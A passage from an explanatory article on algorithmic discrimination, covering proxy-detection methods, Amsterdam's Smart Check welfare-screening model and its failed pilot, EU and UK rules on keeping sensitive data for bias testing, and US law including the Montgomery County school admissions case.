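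The formula adjusts for the size of the group. With a fixed threshold of 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group as outside it if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common if it makes up 3%, so small minorities would have almost no protection. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation.

Sharma suggests altering a flagged feature rather than deleting it, as a lender normally would. For example, a credit history of 40 years reveals that a borrower is fairly old. If the lender records every history longer than 15 years as 15, it hides this but can still distinguish a new borrower from an established one.

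Sharma trains a second model to make less obvious corrections. This model uses a person's other features to calculate how much to add to the flagged one. Training penalises the model for leaving the feature too revealing and for changing it too much. Training requires data on the protected attribute, but scoring a new applicant does not.

Sharma tried this on Californian census data, using it to predict who earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people without a high school diploma were disproportionately from one racial category. Deleting education reduced the chance that the model would rank a high earner above a low earner from 89.6% to 88.7%. With one version of the method, altering education made it much less revealing of race and kept 51% to 89% of its contribution to accuracy, depending on the strength of the correction.

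These results are promising but modest. The lending company Upstart funded the work, employs Sharma and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test examines one feature at a time, so it would miss Amazon's five verbs if each revealed little by itself. It measures whether a feature could act as a proxy, but not whether a model uses it as one. It also doesn't show which kind of discrimination a feature might involve. For example, at B = 3 it flags the distance rule, which would fall far short of exact correspondence in a British court.

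### The case for indirect discrimination

If every proxy counted as direct discrimination, organisations would have to stop using many features that help to predict real risks. Engine size, part-time work and length of credit history, for example, all correlate with sex or age. Treating their use as indirect discrimination lets a court consider how much harm a feature does, how useful it is and whether an alternative would serve the same purpose. The claimant also has less to prove about how the model works, because the claim starts from the model's effects.

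Some scholars think the definition of direct discrimination supports the same conclusion. Nardocci (2026), in *Discrimination Revised*, quotes the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis, who observes that EU law requires a causal link between the treatment and the attribute, while algorithms rely on correlations. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker regards the attribute as a reason for treating someone badly. A model does not regard anything as a reason, so on this account a claimant would probably have to examine the reasons of the people who built or used it.

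Neither argument accounts for the swimming pool case, in which Eastleigh's council did not regard being a man as a reason to charge James and its rule mentioned only pension age. Nardocci does not conclude that proxies belong under indirect discrimination, since they fit that category badly too. A claimant may have to show how several proxies relate to one another and to a protected attribute, without access to the data or the model. She therefore argues for new legal mechanisms.

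A test that required exact correspondence with a protected attribute would be too easy to evade when a model can combine hundreds of features, but one that required only correlation would cover far too much. The but-for question that Weerts and colleagues draw from the cases seems a better guide. Under it, a penalty for women's colleges would be direct discrimination, while the use of distance from home would remain indirect.

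The label matters mainly because it determines which defences are available. If the law treated living near one's parents as equivalent to ethnic origin, DUO would have almost no defence, even with perfect evidence that these students misused the grant more often. Because it is a neutral criterion, DUO could have argued that using it was a proportionate way to prevent misuse. But the ministry admitted that DUO's checking process had been designed without a proper basis, so the state could not credibly make that argument.

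A better-prepared defendant might find it fairly easy to justify an algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses the fear that courts will accept almost any accurate algorithm as justified. An employer could say that identifying good workers is a legitimate aim and that no human method predicts as well. Kelly-Lyth replies that accuracy may only mean that the algorithm predicts the decisions of biased managers. Courts could require the employer to explain why the features matter, and reject a defence that amounts to "trust us". An employer should also have to choose a less biased algorithm if an equally effective one is available.

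The same objection would apply if DUO had defended its rules with the results of its own checks. Inspectors who visit one group more often will find more misuse in that group, just as police find more crime where they patrol.

Kelly-Lyth also asks whether an organisation may use a biased algorithm that is less biased than the people it replaces, a question Amsterdam soon had to face.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

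When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with errors.

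The Fraud Scorecard, an earlier system used by Amsterdam and other cities, counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. The designers of Smart Check left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients. The final model used 15 features, among them the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. People can inspect how this type of model works fairly easily.

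The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, with "investigation-worthy" as the label. This label was partly a matter of opinion, as the city acknowledged, so the model could learn any prejudice that had influenced earlier investigators.

Before using the model on real cases, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation that obtained the code and test results, gives these figures for the original model:

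| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Although the model was given neither nationality nor postcode, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

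By the measure in the last row, however, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were less reliable. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The figures imply that, according to the labels, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others merited investigation. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

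That choice was reasonable, but it could not show that the model was lawful. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts concludes that fairness measures resemble legal tests in some ways but cannot by themselves prove or prevent discrimination, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*.

### How the city reweighted its data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who had not merited investigation.

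An invented set of 100 cases shows how this works. Of 60 Western applicants, 24 merited investigation (40%), as did 28 of 40 non-Western applicants (70%). The overall rate is 52%. A standard way to set the weights is to divide the overall rate of each label by the group's own rate:

| | Merited investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 52 / 40 = 1.30 | 48 / 60 = 0.80 |
| Non-Western | 52 / 70 = 0.74 | 48 / 30 = 1.60 |

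With the weights applied, the 28 non-Western cases that merited investigation count as 20.8, or 52% of 40, and the 24 such Western cases count as 31.2, or 52% of 60. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so a model trained on it is less likely to rely on features that distinguish the two groups. The city needed applicants' nationalities to calculate the weights, but not to run the finished model.

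This is a good correction if prejudiced investigators caused the difference between the groups. But if non-Western applicants really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, the correction teaches the model something false. The city could not tell from its records which was true.

In tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse found that reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants and to women on average but still be unfair to migrant women.

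### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

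The model probably led to too many investigations because it greatly overestimated how common problems were. More than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse suggests the city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The pilot was therefore weak evidence that Smart Check was biased against women, and it provided no evidence that the model was fair.

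Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system that had shown such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

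The Participation Council had opposed the project from the start. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm to check every applicant was disproportionate. This objection would apply even if the model's error rates had been the same for every group.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that going back also meant choosing to accept a biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

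## Rules on keeping protected data to test for bias

Amsterdam found the biases in Smart Check because it could compare the results by sex and nationality, although the model received neither. The Dutch state could not compare DUO's results by ethnic background without help from its statistics office. An organisation can remove a protected attribute from its model and still compare outcomes between groups, but if it deletes the attribute from all its records, it can't even calculate the selection rates that the four-fifths rule compares.

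### The European permission and its conditions

In Europe, the main legal obstacle to keeping such data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 9 forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these as data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so an insurer can compare its prices for men and women under the ordinary rules on personal data, but it needs an exception to compare prices by ethnic group.

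One exception is explicit consent, but it tends to produce patchy data, and people who agree to state their religion may differ from those who refuse. A job applicant may also not feel free to say no. Another exception covers processing that a law authorises for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an authorisation in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

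Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include most of those used for hiring, consumer credit scoring and public benefits, but not those used to price motor insurance.

Article 10(5) no longer exists. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted it and put its contents into a new Article 4a. This regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The conditions are the same as before:

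- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
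- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why no others would do.

The first condition is harder to meet for measuring bias than for correcting it. Anonymised data may be enough to compare approval rates, since the tester only needs each person's group and result. Reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did, requires the group to be attached to each full record. Synthetic data (invented records that imitate real ones) are a poor substitute for either purpose because they reproduce only the group differences in the data used to generate them.

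Two other conditions could make good testing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the company that built its screening software, even though that company is best placed to fix the model. The duty to delete the data once bias has been corrected could make later bias harder to detect. New biases appeared in Smart Check after the city had corrected the first ones, and an organisation that had already deleted its data would have to collect the data again to notice the new biases.

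### Who can use the permission, and from when

Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and extends to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. An employer can now test the screening software it has bought, and a motor insurer can test its prices by ethnic group. These organisations must meet all six conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article particularly emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a model that sends out police patrols and then learns from the arrests.

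The amendment also put the permission to test for bias in a part of the Act that already applies, so that providers could start preparing for the duty to test. That duty will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. The EU postponed this duty because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
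| Permission to use sensitive data under Article 4a | 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to check high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to check high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty mostly does not apply to systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, have only the permission, because Article 4a expressly does not oblige them to test. An organisation that suspects its model is biased may prefer not to test it, because the results could help someone sue the organisation.

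A second omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* explains that the omnibus would expressly let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this change would create "massive loopholes for AI". The dispute is mainly about training AI in general, and Article 4a does not depend on its outcome.

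### The privacy objection

Organisations can misuse or leak sensitive data that they collected for a good purpose. The Dutch tax authority's misuse of nationality data gives people reason to be wary. Some job applicants withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to test for bias when data on protected attributes are missing.

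The EU's data protection authorities raised this concern in a January 2026 joint opinion on the draft AI omnibus. National Law Review reports that they wanted processing under the permission to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. They did not ask legislators to drop the permission. Mondaq reports that they also warned more generally that making the AI Act easier to apply must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

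The European Parliament and Council of the EU reply in the regulation's preamble that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The final text also keeps the words "strictly necessary" for everyone who uses the permission. The public-interest argument is a good answer to the claim that privacy should always come first, since people rejected by a biased model also lose something important. It is less reassuring about small organisations, which may collect ethnicity data with good intentions and then fail to keep it secure. Where possible, it seems safer to have a statistics office link the files and return only totals, as happened with DUO.

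Britain has a broader permission that is not limited to AI. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation when necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not process the data to make decisions about a particular person, or where doing so is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and anyone can tell them in writing to stop using his or her data. In guidance on AI updated in 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an employer whose CV-scoring system does not use religion, though past occupations may act as a proxy for it. The employer collects the religion of a sample of applicants to test for bias. British organisations still have to secure the data and justify collecting them, but they do not face the AI Act's specific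 list of conditions.

### Guessing the attribute from names and addresses

Testers who do not have the data usually guess each person's group, as American lenders do from surnames and neighbourhoods. They can use the estimated probabilities directly or assign each person to the most likely group. Guessing may not avoid the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and similar reasoning could apply to a deliberate guess at ethnicity.

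Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make a model look either more or less biased than it is. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants and approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones. If the tester mislabels a random fifth of each group, the measured rates will be 44% and 56%, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like one of 12.

Now suppose the method identifies only the half of Black applicants who live in segregated neighbourhoods and labels everyone else white. If the lender approves 30% of the Black applicants the method identifies and 50% of the other Black applicants, the measured gap is about 27 points.

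A model can even be perfectly fair between guessed groups and unfair between the real ones. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove this with a counterexample, while noting that the result may be considered folklore in their field. Here is the same example with 2,000 loan applicants, half of them from group A and half from group B:

- In group A, 800 people have low scores and 200 have high scores.
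- In group B, 600 people have middling scores and 400 have high scores.

The tester labels everyone with a low score as A and everyone else as B, and these labels are right for 90% of the applicants. The developer then adjusts the scores, keeping the order within each labelled group, until both labelled groups have the same distribution of scores. The lender approves everyone in the top half.

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
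|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Labelled B | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| Really A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Really B | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The real approval rate for group B is two-thirds of the rate for group A, which fails the four-fifths rule, but an audit using the tester's labels would find no gap. The real gap arises because the tester labelled 200 high scorers from group A as B. They are all approved, and take up places that the adjustment was supposed to give to group B.

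The tester's mistakes have such a large effect here because they all involve people with high scores. If mistakes were unrelated to scores within each real group, they could shrink the measured gap, as in the random example, but could hide it completely only if the labels were no better than chance. When a tester guesses race from names and addresses, the mistakes are probably related to scores. For example, a Black applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood is harder to identify as Black and may also have a higher income than one in a segregated neighbourhood.

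Generali Lince and colleagues also tested their own method for correcting a model, which uses the probability that each person belongs to a group instead of a single label. On American data about law students' grades and local crime rates, it generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the usual correction with guessed labels. The method doesn't need a new applicant's group, but somebody still has to collect protected data, because learning to estimate the probabilities requires records that include people's real groups.

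### Measuring outcomes, building models and scoring people

Under American discrimination law, how an organisation uses protected data matters more than whether it holds them. A lender that knows or estimates its applicants' race might use that information to compare approval rates between groups, to train a model or choose between models, or as an input when the model scores each applicant.

Scoring people by race is disparate treatment, because two applicants with otherwise identical files can get different answers based only on their race. This is true even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group or correct a known error.

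Comparing outcomes does not itself change anyone's result, but it can lead the organisation to change its policy because of race. The CFPB raised this concern as part of its objection to the effects test.

The law is unsettled when an organisation uses race to build a model that does not take race as an input. Reweighting and searches for less discriminatory alternatives both do this, and the insurers' discrimination-free price uses a protected attribute in the same way. The finished model gives an application the same score whatever the applicant's race. However, some people it rejects would have been approved by the model the organisation would otherwise have used, and they could argue that they lost out because the organisation took account of race.

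Both sides can find support in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's firefighters. The Supreme Court ruled against the city for discarding the results of an exam because of the candidates' race, but it said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. Choosing between models before anyone has applied looks more like designing a test, while replacing a model after seeing which applicants it rejected looks more like discarding the results. Regularly retraining a model on recent applications falls somewhere in between, and the Supreme Court has not said how the distinction applies to that practice.

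Federal agencies have become more hostile to this use of race, as the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 shows. Under the CFPB's new commentary on Regulation B, a lender that drops address history from its model to approve more Black applicants might have to explain why this is not designing a neutral criterion to advantage a group.

### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about neutral criteria that officials allegedly chose for their effect on racial groups. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, and does not involve a predictive model. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the dispute began about ten years ago, when the school district hired consultants to review its admissions. The district then began considering poverty at applicants' schools.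 The share of Asian American students fell because many of them came from more affluent schools.

A group of parents, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in 2020. Soon after, the district replaced its policy with a lottery. Students qualify for the lottery through standardised tests, but those at more affluent schools need higher scores. The parents say the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls its plan "a colorblind lottery" and says that neither its history nor its purpose violates the Constitution.

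The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students' share of the places was still at least as large as their share of the applicants. The appeals court relied on its earlier decision about a selective high school in Virginia, in which parents had lost partly for the same reason.

Suppose Asian Americans make up 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places, and win 35 places under the new rules, down from 45 under the old ones. By the lower courts' test, the policy has not harmed them, because their 35% share of places is still above their 30% share of applicants. The parents argue that courts should also consider other evidence of discrimination. Otherwise, they say, a government could set racial targets and meet them without any court asking about its intentions, as long as it never mentioned race in the process.

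On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show that the policy harmed it disproportionately in order to prove intentional discrimination. The parents who sued allege that the district discriminated deliberately, so the case does not concern liability for disparate impact. It also does not concern whether schools may openly consider an applicant's race, which the Court largely ruled out for college admissions in 2023. The justices will not decide whether the district discriminated. If the parents win, the lawsuit could resume, and they would still have to prove the district's intent.

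The ruling will apply directly to public bodies, but courts may borrow its reasoning in intentional-discrimination suits against employers and lenders. Suppose a lender switches to a model that approves more Black applicants, and white applicants' approval rate falls but remains the highest of any group. Under the lower courts' approach, a rejected white applicant would have trouble showing that the change harmed white people as a group. If the Supreme Court rejects that approach, the applicant could rely on other evidence of the lender's intentions, and the best might be the lender's records of how it compared the models by race.
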